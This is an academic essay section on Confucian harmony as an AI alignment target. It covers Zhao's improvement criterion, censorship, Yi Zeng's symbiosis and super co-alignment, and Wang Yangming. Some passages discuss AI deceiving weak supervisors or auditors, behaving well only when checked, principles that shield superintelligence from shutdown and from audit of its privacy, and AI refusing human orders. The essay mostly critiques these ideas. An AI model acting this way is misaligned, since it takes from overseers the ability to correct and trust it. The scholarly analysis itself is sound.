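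By Yan Zi's standard, the chatbot has only agreed with each sibling, which he compared to seasoning water with water. An assistant that aimed at harmony would mention to the eldest what a nursing home can't supply, and to the daughter nearby what a fall might do. If all three asked together, it might suggest that one pays, one visits and one deals with the doctors, and it would ask what their mother wants. It would not draft a bland statement that everyone could sign, because that would hide their disagreement. It could do most of this with one sibling alone, without passing on what the others had said, as long as it kept in mind that there are others.

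Contentment is a poor measure of whether such an assistant has succeeded. The review describes a couple who both believe that women should do the housework, although the wife is a very busy cardiologist. One evening she faints from exhaustion in the kitchen. Her husband realises that he has not been a caring partner and takes over almost all the chores. A survey the day before might have found both of them satisfied. The reviewer concludes that people who create a new way of living together usually also discover the truth, which here was that the wife had been doing too much. An assistant that kept the couple's evenings pleasant would have delayed this discovery.

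### Zhao's criterion

Zhao comes close to giving engineers a formula. In 2009 he named two strategies after Confucius. In a "Confucian equilibrium", X benefits if Y benefits, and loses if Y loses. In a "Confucian Improvement", X attains fulfilment if Y does, so each best serves his own fulfilment by promoting the other's. Zhao writes "if" rather than "if and only if", but he means the condition to hold for any two players, so swapping X and Y gives the "only if" half. He uses the stronger wording in an interview with Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, where he says that "one improves if-and-only-if all others improve".

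He presents this as better than a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If u is a person's position before a change and v the position after it, then:

- Pareto improvement: v ≥ u for everyone, and v > u for at least one person.
- Confucian improvement: v > u for everyone.

Taken literally, Zhao's sentence also holds when nobody gains, such as when everyone falls from 5 to 4, so the formula adds that somebody must gain. Some economists already call a change that satisfies the formula a strict Pareto improvement.

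Suppose two people start at (5, 5), meaning that each has 5 units of whatever matters to them. Several changes are possible:

| Result | Sum | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | 14 | Yes | No |
| (6, 6) | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| (100, 5) | 105 | Yes | No |
| (5.1, 5.1) | 10.2 | Yes | Yes |
| (99, 6) | 105 | Yes | Yes |

Adding up preferences favors (9, 5) over (6, 6), while Zhao would choose (6, 6). Many people would side with Zhao, since giving up 2 units in total seems reasonable if it leaves nobody out. But he would also have to choose (5.1, 5.1) over (100, 5), which leaves one person 94.9 units worse off and the other 0.1 better off.

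The best defence of the criterion is that it gives the luckier person a reason to share. If the units are money, the person with 100 can hand over 1, giving (99, 6), which is a Confucian improvement and leaves both people far better off than (5.1, 5.1). Adding up would rank (100, 5) and (99, 6) equally. But people cannot hand over health or sleep, and for such goods the criterion rules out a large benefit for one person because the other gets nothing. The threshold is also abrupt, since (100, 5.1) would pass.

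Zhao's criterion has an advantage over adding because it doesn't require measuring two people's gains on the same scale. Suppose we write the second person's position in units a tenth as large, so that her 5 becomes 50 and her 6 becomes 60. The first two rows become (9, 50) and (6, 60), with sums of 59 and 66, so adding them now ranks higher the change it ranked lower before. Zhao's verdict stays the same because it depends only on whether each person gains.

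A developer would still need that information about every party. A reward model trained on pooled choices can't supply it, because its rewards don't show whether the annotators disagreed, so the developer would have to estimate gains separately for each person or group. Zhao's revision of *shu* (reciprocity) also requires information about each person. He thinks the traditional rule lets one person decide for everyone what is good, and rewrites it as "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them". The revised rule suits a machine better because the machine doesn't need to have wishes of its own to consult, but it makes the machine depend entirely on learning other people's wishes.

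The requirement also becomes very strict as the number of people grows. If a change to a chatbot has a 99% chance of benefiting each user, independently of the rest, the chance that it benefits all of them is 37% for 100 users and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 users. A developer who applied the criterion to individuals could almost never release a change. In practice it would have to apply to groups, and someone would have to decide how to divide users into them.

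### Better off than what?

*Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a November 2019 discussion of Zhao's work in which Luise Müller asks what baseline defines a gain. The siblings show why this matters. If the daughter who lives nearby has been doing all the caring, their positions might be 2 for her and 8 for each of the others. A fairer division of the work would give (5, 7, 7). This is not a Confucian improvement, because two of the siblings lose, although by Li's definition the family would surely be more harmonious. Even adding up the positions gives a better verdict here, since the sum rises from 18 to 19. Zhao could reply that the other two also gain from having a sister who isn't exhausted, but then the verdict depends on how someone scores that benefit.

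Walter Pfannkuche objects that Pareto improvements are possible even under slavery. An owner who hands out thicker blankets may leave both himself and his slaves better off than before, and this would pass Zhao's test too. Freeing the slaves would fail it, because the owner would lose. Stefan Gosepath adds that the criterion does not require equal gains, so a strong party could dominate the others for a long time while giving them small benefits.

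Zhao concedes in his answers that Confucian improvement cannot produce a perfectly just society or bring everyone to the same level of wellbeing, though he still thinks it better than the alternatives. He responds to Müller by arguing that people can only exist alongside others, so their safest strategy is to put reducing hostility before increasing private gain. He admits that this argument is purely theoretical and does not settle which practical strategy would work, and he names no baseline.

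In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos*, Zhao gives a more practical version of the argument. He imagines a game in which players copy whatever strategy has succeeded for others. A hostile strategy stops working once everyone has copied it, while one that puts coexistence first keeps working however many people adopt it. This explains why people might want an arrangement that ties their gains together, such as the one Zhao remembers from Chinese villages, where neighbours took turns helping with one another's harvests without payment. It doesn't explain how people would reach such an arrangement when one of them is already winning.

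In Zhao and Debray's *Tianxia*, the French political philosopher Régis Debray argues that unity requires a dominating power, and that the world would need a conductor to keep everyone playing from the same score. Zhao answers that in his scheme "the system itself is king", rather as in Switzerland, where some citizens can't name their president. With an AI system, whoever sets the baseline, estimates the gains and draws the groups acts as the conductor, and for now that is usually the developer. The developer can also gain from the system. If the makers of the widower's chatbot earn more the longer he talks, they can prosper while he loses his friends, which Zhao's criterion forbids. When another speaker in Berlin asked where companies fit into the system, Zhao said that he had hardly studied them.

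### Counting what people dislike

Zhao has also proposed a voting rule that is much easier to compute. Each person casts one vote for an option they like and one against an option they dislike, and the option with the highest net support wins. In his example, option A has 51% in favour and 31% against, for a net 20%. Option B has 41% in favour and 11% against, for a net 30%, so B wins although fewer people like it.

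This would change the data that developers collect. An annotator who compares two answers can't record that both are offensive, but votes against would let her do so. Zhao says that dislike matters even more than liking, though his formula weights them equally. He doesn't call the rule a measure of harmony, but it fits his aim of reducing hostility first. It also fits Liu's rule that a robot should avoid what people like least.

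In a further stage of his scheme, a committee of scientists can approve or veto what the public has chosen. Hanafi asks who would nominate the experts, given that they often divide along political lines. Zhao suggests relying on reputation, such as major prizes, and admits there is no perfect solution. A developer who let a panel of experts overrule annotators would face the same question.

### Harmony in Chinese AI policy

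The word "harmony" also appears in official AI principles. The Beijing AI Principles, which research institutes, universities and companies published in May 2019, include the heading "Harmony and Cooperation". That section calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions, partly to avoid a malicious race to develop AI, so the harmony it describes is between institutions and countries. The following month, a national expert committee issued eight governance principles, the first of which is "Harmony and friendship". Yi Zeng and colleagues use the phrase "harmonious symbiosis" for relations between people and machines.

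Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare China's eight national principles with seven requirements that an EU expert group drew up. Both lists cover fairness, privacy and safety, but Fung and Etienne argue that similar words express different aims. The European requirements protect individuals against known harms, while the Chinese principles direct developers towards the good of society as a whole. Under fairness, the EU group lists characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee discusses regional disparities, the upgrading of all industries and data monopolies. The EU group requires AI to be fair, but the Chinese committee writes that it should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Both lists protect personal data from companies, but the Chinese state keeps full access to it. Fung and Etienne think the two lists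 complement each other and recommend adopting both.

They trace the Chinese approach to Confucian harmony, which they describe as a balance that people achieve by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict. This is closer to the mere peace that Li rejects than to his own view, in which tension between different parties sustains harmony. Their cultural explanation is also less well supported than the comparison itself. They note that Japan has a similar Confucian and Buddhist heritage but relatively low trust in government. They also note that Chinese reformers repudiated Confucian values in 1919, and that leaders revived the "harmonious society" only decades later. The committee that wrote "harmony" in 2019 may have been following recent political usage more than the *Analects*.

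### Harmony and censorship

The most serious objection to harmony as an alignment target comes from that political usage. Fung and Etienne explain that China outlaws disinformation, and that Confucian societies do not tolerate it because they see it as spreading discord. But an official who decides what counts as discord can remove a true complaint as easily as a false rumour. Chinese internet users have long joked that the censors "harmonise" a post when they delete it. Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin discussion, says that Confucian ethics places its moral exemplar at the top of the state, and that autocrats have used its values to keep themselves in power. At the same discussion, Robin Celikates asked who defines harmony, since defining it is already a political act. Zhao replied that the Chinese term *he* means compatibility, which he considers a fact about whether things can exist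 together, not the value of any one culture. That doesn't answer Celikates, because someone still has to judge whether a newspaper is compatible with a government.

A better reply is that the classical texts condemn this use of the word. Yan Zi was correcting a ruler who wanted agreement. Shi Bo, a scholar-minister two centuries earlier, praised the ancient kings for choosing ministers who could object to their decisions, and said that harmony makes things flourish while sameness makes them perish. Li writes that monopoly and hegemony go against the spirit of harmony. According to *Tension and harmony* (2017), a comment on his book, he wants to reclaim the word from people who take it to mean static conformity or well-disguised conflict.

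This shows that censors misuse the word, but it doesn't give their critics much protection. Yan Zi and Shi Bo were thinking of ministers, whom a ruler chooses and can dismiss. The cook in their analogy also reduces whatever is excessive, and a censor could claim to do the same. Nothing in the analogy gives dissenters a right to remain. Zhao seems to recognise the problem. He told Feger that the lack of a concept of individual autonomy had brought China many disasters, and that Chinese philosophy should adopt the concept. He also wants to remove hierarchy from the older theory. If people have a secure right to object, they can work towards harmony together, and an official can't cite it as a reason to silence them.

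The same distinction applies to chatbots, and it matters in practice in China, where the law regulates what chatbots may say. If a factory worker asks why her colleagues are on strike, a chatbot that changes the subject to avoid conflict is aiming at sameness. One that aims at *he* would give the strikers' reasons in words they would recognise, give the management's reasons too, and help her decide what to say to her colleagues. A developer could test for this by asking people who hold an unpopular view whether the model states it fairly, and checking that it still does so when most users would rather not hear it.

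### The test of influence

Zhao cites the tradition and takes his criterion from it, so the answer to (a) is yes. But he is writing about world order. In the Berlin discussion he lists AI among the global problems that his world system should control, and in the interview with Hanafi he imagines advanced AI helping people make public decisions. He doesn't ask in either what an AI system should be aligned with, so the answer to (b) is no for AI. His criterion could change a training objective, because it sometimes ranks options differently than adding up preferences does. But he doesn't apply it to any AI system, so the answers to (c) and (d) are no for now.

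The 2019 national principles include harmony as a heading, and Fung and Etienne read them as Confucian, so the answer to (a) is a qualified yes. The answer to (c) is no, because the principles contain no objective, dataset or measure that a developer could use to judge whether a system was harmonious. In 2021, Fung and Etienne thought it nearly impossible to build explicit ethical standards into systems that learn statistically from data. A developer who uses constitutional AI could now add a principle such as "help people who disagree to live together without hiding their disagreement". Professional mediators would give much the same advice, so a fair comparison for (d) would need a version of the model that uses the mediators' advice.

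Zhao's criterion would be easier to test. A developer could rank answers that several groups have already rated, first by the sum of the ratings and then by whether every group gains, and ask people from all the groups to judge the cases where the two rankings disagree.

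## Human–AI symbiosis and jointly shaped values

Zhao and Li wrote mainly about harmony among people. Yi Zeng, who leads a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, wants that harmony to include AI systems. He expects some future systems to be alive and more intelligent than humans, and he thinks people will have to work with them to decide the values both live by. He calls this arrangement symbiosis, a term from biology for different species living closely together. His 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, already contrasted human-centric visions of AI with visions centred on ecology or the cosmos, and included the phrases "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis".

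### Duties for humans, for advanced AI and for both

The fullest list of duties comes from Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. They treat today's AI systems as lifeless tools. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans in every kind of thinking, and superintelligence, which would surpass them in every kind, as living beings, but offer no test for whether a machine is alive. Their future society has at least nine forms of life, since it also includes people with brain implants, "digital humans" (copies of people's minds running on computers), animals, plants, and artificial animals and plants.

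There are 22 principles, which come to roughly this:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence (11 principles) | Take after natural intelligence; have consciousness, emotion, and at least as much empathy as humans; keep people safe; respect privacy; clear up misunderstandings of humans; help people transform themselves if they ask; follow human morality and law; protect their own existence without endangering others |
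| Humans (6) | Respect all life, including artificial life; not do to other beings what they would not want done to themselves; respect the privacy of AI; not discriminate; check the beings they create; adapt the law |
| Both (5) | Respect each other's values and autonomy; respect different levels of intelligence; cooperate and reconcile conflicts; build trust; protect the natural world |

Several of the eleven principles for AI are really instructions to engineers, since nothing can have a duty to become conscious. The others would bind the AI systems themselves, and some give AI considerable protection.

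Shutting a system down is one example. Humans may threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as a group only if the group poses an extreme risk to human existence, not merely because people would be better off without it. Suppose one kind of superintelligence has taken over most paid work in a country, and its people are safe and fed but miserable. They could restrict it by law but could not end it. A single system has less protection, because a court could decide not to keep it alive if it broke the law. These rules would be reasonable for a living being with interests of its own. If the systems are not alive, people would have given up an important safeguard for nothing.

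Privacy raises a similar problem. People should respect the privacy of AI as long as it poses no actual challenge to human safety, but an auditor often has to look inside a system to find out whether it does. Zeng, Lu and Sun partly address this by requiring an AI system to explain any private matters that concern humans. This requirement only helps if the system is honest, and the auditor was trying to check that.

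The empathy principle for humans is close to *shu* (reciprocity) and takes the same negative form as in the *Analects*. It works less well between very different beings. Most people would hate to be switched off for a weekend or copied a thousand times, but a machine might not mind either of these. Zhao's version would suit this case better because it starts from what the other party dislikes. But people would then have to ask the system what it dislikes, and its developer's training would have shaped the answer.

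### Super co-alignment

Zeng's later work turns these principles into a research programme. OpenAI used "superalignment" for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Superalignment* that alignment should run in both directions, a proposal they call super co-alignment. It has two parts, and developers would start on both while people can still control AI.

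The external half is oversight, in which automated tools test a system's values from many angles, find where it goes wrong, and trace the cause in terms people can follow. For example, a tool might find that a hospital's assistant gives shorter answers to patients who write poorly, trace this to the training data, and suggest a correction. People would make the final decision. Because human values change, the tests and safety limits would have to change too.

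The intrinsic half is meant to make the system care. Zeng and colleagues want to build it in stages, starting with a sense of self that includes a sense of its own body, a memory of its own experience, and an awareness of what it can do and how its actions affect others. The system would then learn to distinguish itself from others, infer what they believe and want (theory of mind), and share something of what they feel (affective empathy). Moral intuition would grow out of this, followed by moral reasoning.

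They base the sequence on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of morality, in which mammals' care for their young gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. They suggest that current AI is at the stage of a child and that now is the time to teach it.

Zeng and colleagues want both oversight and empathy because theory of mind can be used to help people or to deceive them. An assistant that is good at reading people may notice that a patient is too embarrassed to ask about a symptom, but the same ability would help it hide a mistake from an auditor. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents. Oversight would set limits the system may not cross, and empathy would give it some understanding of why those limits matter.

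### Does the argument hold?

The case for super co-alignment can be set out in four steps:

1. People cannot supervise a system whose abilities far exceed their own.
2. Values that people impose on such a system from outside will not last.
3. A system with a self and with empathy would care about people of its own accord.
4. Humans and advanced AI should therefore shape their values together.

Supervising AI systems gets harder as they improve. If two answers to a chemistry question look equally good to an annotator, RLHF gives them equal rewards, and the model doesn't learn which is true. Researchers have partial remedies, such as letting two AI systems debate in front of a human judge or splitting a task into pieces small enough to check. Zeng and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 under the supervision of a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4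 still recovered much of its full ability. They reply that a strong model might deceive a weak supervisor without being caught, which is a fair worry because the experiment measured ability, not honesty.

Still, people often oversee work they could not do themselves. Few hospital managers can perform heart surgery, but they can count how many patients survive it. Such checks work when results appear soon and are hard to fake, so a more careful version of the first claim would limit it to cases where results come late or the system can hide them. This version also suits Zeng and colleagues better, because if oversight failed completely, the external half of their own programme would be useless when it was most needed.

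They give two main reasons for thinking that imposed values will not last. Someone may tamper with the reward meant to instil them, and a superintelligence would have both the ability and the will to improve on a value system centred on humans. The first is a good reason for better security. The second needs more support, because a system able to change its values may not want to. An agent judges a proposed change to its values by the values it already has. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it gave her more free time, and greater intelligence would make her better at avoiding it. A more capable system might therefore hold on to its values more firmly, including bad ones.

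There is also a problem of consistency, because designers would impose empathy too, by choosing the architecture and training that produce it. If imposed values fade, imposed empathy might fade with them, unless values learned as concern for others are more durable than values learned as rules. That may be true, and researchers could test it by training one system to follow a rule against harming others and another to respond to others' distress, then training both further on a task that rewards harm to see which one avoids harm for longer.

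Zeng and colleagues introduce the case for empathy by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. But gorillas are endangered even though humans have selves, theory of mind and empathy. Churchland's account helps explain why, since care that began with one's own young weakens as it spreads to more distant creatures. A superintelligence would have to extend its care to beings as far below it as gorillas are below us, or further.

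Their answer is that the system would grow up with humans and keep the empathy it learned in its early years as it became stronger. This is possible, but having been children does not always make people kind to children. In the 2023 principles, Zeng, Lu and Sun argue that because a superintelligence surpasses humans in every cognitive ability, it will probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. This argument works for the part of empathy that consists in understanding people, but not for altruism, because a confidence trickster can understand his victim perfectly and use that understanding to cheat him.

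A self also gives a system something to protect. An agent that can be harmed may understand harm better, but its interests will sometimes conflict with ours. So far, the evidence that empathy would outweigh self-interest in these conflicts comes from simple agents, including a simulated one that breaks a vat to rescue someone. The next section examines this evidence.

Even if all this were right, it would not follow that AI should help decide the values. A system that cared about people might want them to settle their own values, as a good nurse leaves the decision about an operation to the patient, and one that did not care would have no reason to keep an agreement once it could break it. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing would guarantee harmony, but think jointly made values would give a superintelligence good reasons to live peacefully with humans. The better arguments for their conclusion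 are that people tend to keep rules they helped to make and that, if AI systems really are living beings, it would be unfair to make the rules without them.

It would be hard to know whose views an AI system was contributing, though. Suppose a company's AGI asks for stronger privacy rights for AI, and these rights would also keep regulators out of the company's data centres. Nobody could easily tell whether the AGI was expressing its own interest or repeating what its training favoured.

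The result of shaping values together would also depend on who gives way faster. Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 for how much weight the interests of wild animals get when they conflict with human convenience. People start at h and the AI at a. Every year people move a fraction p of the remaining distance towards the AI, and the AI moves a fraction q towards people. They end up agreeing at

(q × h + p × a) / (p + q)

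If people start at 0 and the AI at 100, and people move 1% a year while the AI moves 9%, they meet at 10. If the speeds are reversed, they meet at 90. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides, Zeng writes that AI adapts easily and that human minds change much more slowly. If so, the meeting point would be close to where people began. But a superintelligence that argued far better than anyone else might persuade everybody else while hardly changing its own values. Real values do not lie on a single scale, but the example still shows a gap in the proposal, because neither the formula nor the process it imitates accounts for which side had the better values to begin with.

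### Who has the last word?

Zeng and colleagues say that external oversight should rest on a "human-centered ultimate decision". Later in the paper, they write that no reasonable logic implies that AGI "should and would stay with conventional human values". They expect AGI to improve on human-centred values, in a world where humans may not be the most intelligent species. Two sentences later, they hope for a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric".

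Part of the difficulty comes from confusing a prediction with a judgement. Even if a superintelligence *would* abandon some human values, it doesn't follow that it *should*, just as expecting teenagers to shoplift is no reason to approve of it. The word "conventional" also covers very different values. Many people would be glad if a wiser being persuaded us to give up factory farming, but not if it decided to abandon the rule against killing people.

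The passages can be reconciled if humans decide until AI reaches the level of AGI and both decide afterwards. Zeng and colleagues support this when they say that the shared values apply only to AI at that level, because a lesser system could not help to design them. But humans would then lose sole authority when the stakes were highest. Somebody would also have to certify that AI had reached that level, and both a system and its maker could gain from early certification. Under the 2023 definition, a system that outperformed every mathematician but understood grief badly would not yet qualify.

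Control could also be divided by subject, with humans deciding a few fixed limits and the hardest moral conflicts while other values develop jointly. This fits the paper's account of human oversight, which is supposed to provide inviolable "red lines" and set priorities in moral dilemmas. Zeng and colleagues do not make clear whether humans would keep those powers after superintelligence arrives.

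Suppose a city votes to drain a wetland and build flats, and the superintelligence that runs its water system objects that the birds there have nowhere else to go. If humans and AI share authority by then, the city and the system have to reconcile their interests through empathy and altruism, as the 2023 principles recommend, and no rule settles the matter if they fail. If humans keep the last word on hard conflicts, the city drains the wetland. That rule gives a clear answer, but it would also let the city go ahead if it had voted for something cruel.

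Zeng returned briefly to the idea of human–AI partnership in July 2026. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, Zeng (2026) wrote that the theme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, "Intelligent Partners, Co-creating the Future", raised the question of whether AI could become a "genuine partner" for humanity. He left the question open and said that answering it would take global collaboration. Most of the article is about international governance, including a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that 29 countries had signed up to. He described China's approach as "people-centered" and did not mention rights for AI or jointly shaped values. The omission is weak evidence of any change of mind, since a newspaper article about diplomacy would be an odd place to raise these topics.

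### Wang Yangming and the training of AI

Only one of the 2025 paper's 57 references is a classical Chinese text: *Instructions for Practical Living*, a record of conversations with the Ming dynasty official and philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). Wang taught that everyone has *liangzhi* (良知), an innate knowledge of good and evil. Even a thief has it, which is why he feels uneasy when someone sees him, but his selfish desires cover it up. Moral effort means clearing away those desires.

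Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences, which Zeng and colleagues apply to AI training, including RLHF. The table pairs each sentence with its nearest counterpart in building a language model.

| The teaching | Nearest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| The mind in itself has neither good nor evil | A network before training |
| When intentions stir, there is good and evil | A model trained on human writing, both kind and cruel |
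| Knowing good and evil is *liangzhi* | What Zeng and colleagues think AI still lacks |
| Doing good and removing evil is *gewu* (格物), putting things right | RLHF, which makes good answers likelier and bad ones rarer |

Zeng and colleagues criticize RLHF for correcting a model's conduct directly, although the model doesn't understand why one answer is better. They write that AI systems lack an awareness of what is harmful, and that training them without it may produce only superficial alignment. An example would be a model that behaves well only when it expects a check.

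The opening sentence fits worst. Wang's "mind in itself" is what a person returns to through moral practice, so the best people are closest to it. A network before training has random settings and produces noise, and nobody wants a trained model to return to that state.

The sentence about knowing is more problematic because Wang's *liangzhi* is innate. A teacher can help a pupil uncover it but cannot instill it, whereas an engineer would have to instill it in a machine. Zeng and colleagues could reply that evolution gave humans their moral sense and that designers could do the same for machines. That is a reasonable research aim, but it comes from Churchland's theory of how morality evolved and does not depend on Wang. One could also argue that a model does acquire a kind of moral knowledge from human writing, since most chatbots can explain why it is wrong to cheat a widow out of her savings.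 On that view, models lack a connection between what they can explain and what they do.

Zeng's slides mention a related view of Wang's under the heading "Unity of Knowledge and Action". For Wang, someone who can talk about filial piety but neglects his parents does not yet know what it is. By this standard, a model that condemns deception and then deceives its trainers does not know what honesty is. This describes the failure well but gives engineers little new to measure, because the only evidence of knowledge is conduct, which developers already test.

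RLHF is also an odd match for the fourth sentence, because annotators and developers correct the model, whereas Wang taught that people should correct themselves. Constitutional AI is somewhat closer, since the model criticises and revises its own answers, although it follows principles that someone else wrote.

*Instructions for Practical Living* records a disagreement between two of Wang's students about the four sentences. Wang Ji argued that if the mind itself is beyond good and evil, then so are its intentions, which would leave little need for moral effort. Qian Dehong answered that habit has clouded people's minds, so they need the daily work of doing good and removing evil. Wang told them that each was right for a different kind of student and that they should learn from each other. The passage would have been useful to Zeng and colleagues. Like Wang, they decline to choose between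 cultivation from within and steady correction, because a being that is not yet wise needs the correction.

Zeng's slides draw on the tradition more widely, offering the *junzi*, the exemplary person of Confucianism, as a model for AGI and superintelligence alongside Daoist and Buddhist ideals of the person. They also describe three long-term visions of AI, as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy, and associate the last with most Western countries. Confucius's remark that the exemplary person is not a vessel, which Seok discussed, would support seeing an exemplary AI as a partner rather than a tool. The slides trace harmony to Confucius and add the African idea of Ubuntu and the Japanese *wa*, which they explain as a peaceful unity and conformity in which members put the community before their own interests. That is closer to *tong* (sameness) than to Confucian harmony, because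 if AI systems and people lived together in that way, one side would have to stop objecting.

### Symbiosis from other starting points

The Chinese phrase for "value symbiosis" appears in the title of a paper by Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, does not cite Zeng and draws his idea of symbiosis mainly from European and American philosophy.

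Xia begins with stories such as that of King Midas. He reads them as warnings about machines with too little common sense, though people usually tell them as warnings about machines that are too clever. Anyone with common sense knows that a man who wants gold does not want his dinner turned into it. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia argues that much of this common sense is not written down anywhere. No one writes down how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, and nurses learn how to move a frail patient gently by doing it. Rating an AI's answers conveys very little of this knowledge.

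Common sense also involves knowing what to ignore. Xia retells Daniel Dennett's story of a robot sent to fetch a battery from a room. The battery is on a wagon with a bomb, so the robot wheels out both, and the bomb explodes. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, including any effect on the colour of the walls, and is still calculating when the bomb goes off. A third runs out of time sorting the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones. Xia thinks people avoid this problem because their bodies have needs, which make some things matter to them. He concludes that AI will need a vulnerable body that it has to maintain.

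A machine like that would form its own values, and they might be hostile to humans. Xia therefore proposes two principles. Mutual benefit means that each side's flourishing should be a condition of the other's. Mutual recognition means that each should value the other for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. Recognition is necessary because people also fight over religion and respect, and Xia expects machines with values to do the same.

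Large language models have weakened the argument that leads to these principles. They have no bodies and still learn a lot of common sense from text, although *NormGym* showed how badly they can do with unfamiliar local rules. If common sense doesn't require a vulnerable body, the simplest way to avoid a machine with hostile needs is to build one without needs. Xia doesn't insist on building a machine with needs. He describes a spiral in which each new technology solves one problem and causes another, and he declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis because he thinks they suit different kinds of AI.

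His suggestions for mutual benefit come from ecology, where two species that live in exactly the same way cannot share a territory for long. Designers might make machines prefer deserts, leaving the sunny fields to people. Machines might carry bricks while people write poems, a division of labour similar to Bell and Wang's hierarchy. People might also keep control of the electricity. He adds that designers should not let a superintelligence learn to produce everything it needs or become more general than humans. This is sound advice, though a system limited in these ways would hardly count as a superintelligence.

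Xia's account looks very Confucian. His wording of mutual benefit is almost the same as Zhao's Confucian improvement, in which one side gains only if the other does, but he cites Zhao only for a separate idea, "trans-subjectivity", or understanding between different cultural communities. For mutual benefit he cites ecologists and J. C. R. Licklider, an American who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. For recognition he relies on Axel Honneth, Charles Taylor and Edmund Husserl.

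A supporter of liberal democracy can also argue for symbiosis, whether or not AI is alive. If an AGI always tries to do what its operator wants, the operator gains enormous power, and sooner or later some operator will abuse it. Laws can restrict who uses the system, but a leader who ignored the law would still have an obedient machine, and other people might be too weak to stop him. One remedy is to build AGI that no individual can command. It would be more like a public institution with its own norms, as universities have academic freedom and courts have constitutions. People and the AGI would live together on terms that suited both.

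On this view, AI independence is valuable because it protects people from one another, whereas Zeng wants it partly because he thinks AI will deserve it. Both approaches have the same drawback, since a system that can refuse a dictator's orders can also refuse a court's. Its designers would have to get its values right before giving up control, and if they could do that reliably, much of the original alignment problem would already be solved. They would also have to choose whether to share the system with undemocratic countries. Sharing it might weaken its commitment to rights, and refusing would leave those countries to build their own.

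In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, argue that developers should build AI that is good at doing research with humans, from choosing problems to analysing errors, rather than AI that improves itself without people. Humans and AI would also jointly develop safety methods, values and constitutions. Each would improve the other, with the aim of "co-superintelligence", in which both people and machines become far more capable.

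Weston and Foerster's proposal is easier to act on than Zeng's. They want benchmarks that measure how well a model collaborates with a researcher, and training that raises the scores, much as developers have improved models' coding by concentrating on it. They report no such benchmark yet. They also claim that working together would be faster than full automation as well as safer. This is plausible while humans and AI are good at different things. But they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and after that a researcher who checks every step will slow the work down, so a competitor who removed her would gain time. The case for keeping her would then rest on safety, and somebody would have to be willing to accept the delay.

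They want humans to remain a necessary part of all decisions, so humans would keep the last word. They do not discuss what AI might be owed. The values would still be joint in one sense, which raises a difficulty that Zeng's programme shares. Suppose a model drafts clauses for its own constitution, and researchers approve the ones that sound wise. The developers train the next model on those clauses, and it drafts more. After five rounds the researchers may have learned something about ethics from the model, or they may just have got used to its phrasing.

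In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) draw on cognitive science to argue that a person and an AI assistant increasingly form a single thinking system, and that alignment has to come from how the two regulate each other. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person hands over judgement without reflection. To measure how closely the two are coupled, they suggest that researchers could compute the mutual information between their decisions over time, which is how much knowing one party's choices helps to predict the other's. Researchers could also record how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions.

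The divergence measure looks more useful here, because mutual information would be high both for good partners and for a person who copied everything. For the constitution, the developers could track how many of the model's clauses the researchers reject in each round. They could also add a few subtly bad clauses and check whether the researchers still notice them by the fifth round. If the researchers approved more of these each round, the model would be shaping their values without much influence in return.

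### The test of influence

The 2023 principles contain a rule that closely resembles *shu* but do not attribute it to Confucius. The 2025 paper cites Wang Yangming and uses his teaching.

The answer to (b) is mostly no. The problem of superalignment came from OpenAI, and the plan for building empathy follows Churchland and brain research. The goal of a symbiotic society may owe more to the tradition, since Zeng's slides trace it to Confucian harmony. But Xia, the liberal democrat, and Weston and Foerster all arrive at some form of symbiosis without starting from Confucius, so the goal alone is not good evidence of his influence.

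Neither of Zeng's papers reports a new objective, dataset or comparison, so the answers to (c) and (d) are no for the papers themselves. But the intrinsic half of super co-alignment describes work his laboratory had already begun on agents that learn from their own pain and try to relieve the distress of others. If a Chinese idea changed how anyone trained a system in this programme, the change should be visible in those agents.

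## Agents built to show empathy in Beijing laboratories

Many Chinese children know the story of Sima Guang, the eleventh-century historian and statesman. When he was a boy, a playmate fell into a large vat of water, and he smashed the vat to save him. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), who work with Yi Zeng, turned the story into a test for simulated agents in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. Their agent is a small working example of the intrinsic half of super co-alignment.

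### A grid with a person in a vat

The agent moves around a grid of 7 by 5 squares that contains walls, vats and a goal. In some versions a second figure stands inside a vat and never moves. At each step the agent can go up, down, left or right, wait, or smash. Smashing breaks every vat next to the agent, up to four at once. The agent can also walk into a vat, but then it cannot leave before the episode ends.

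Reaching the goal earns 1.00 and each step subtracts 0.01, so a ten-step route earns 0.90 and adding a four-step detour lowers this to 0.86. Tong and colleagues gave no reward for freeing the person and no penalty for breaking a vat, so an agent that learns only from these rewards has no incentive to help the person or protect the vats.

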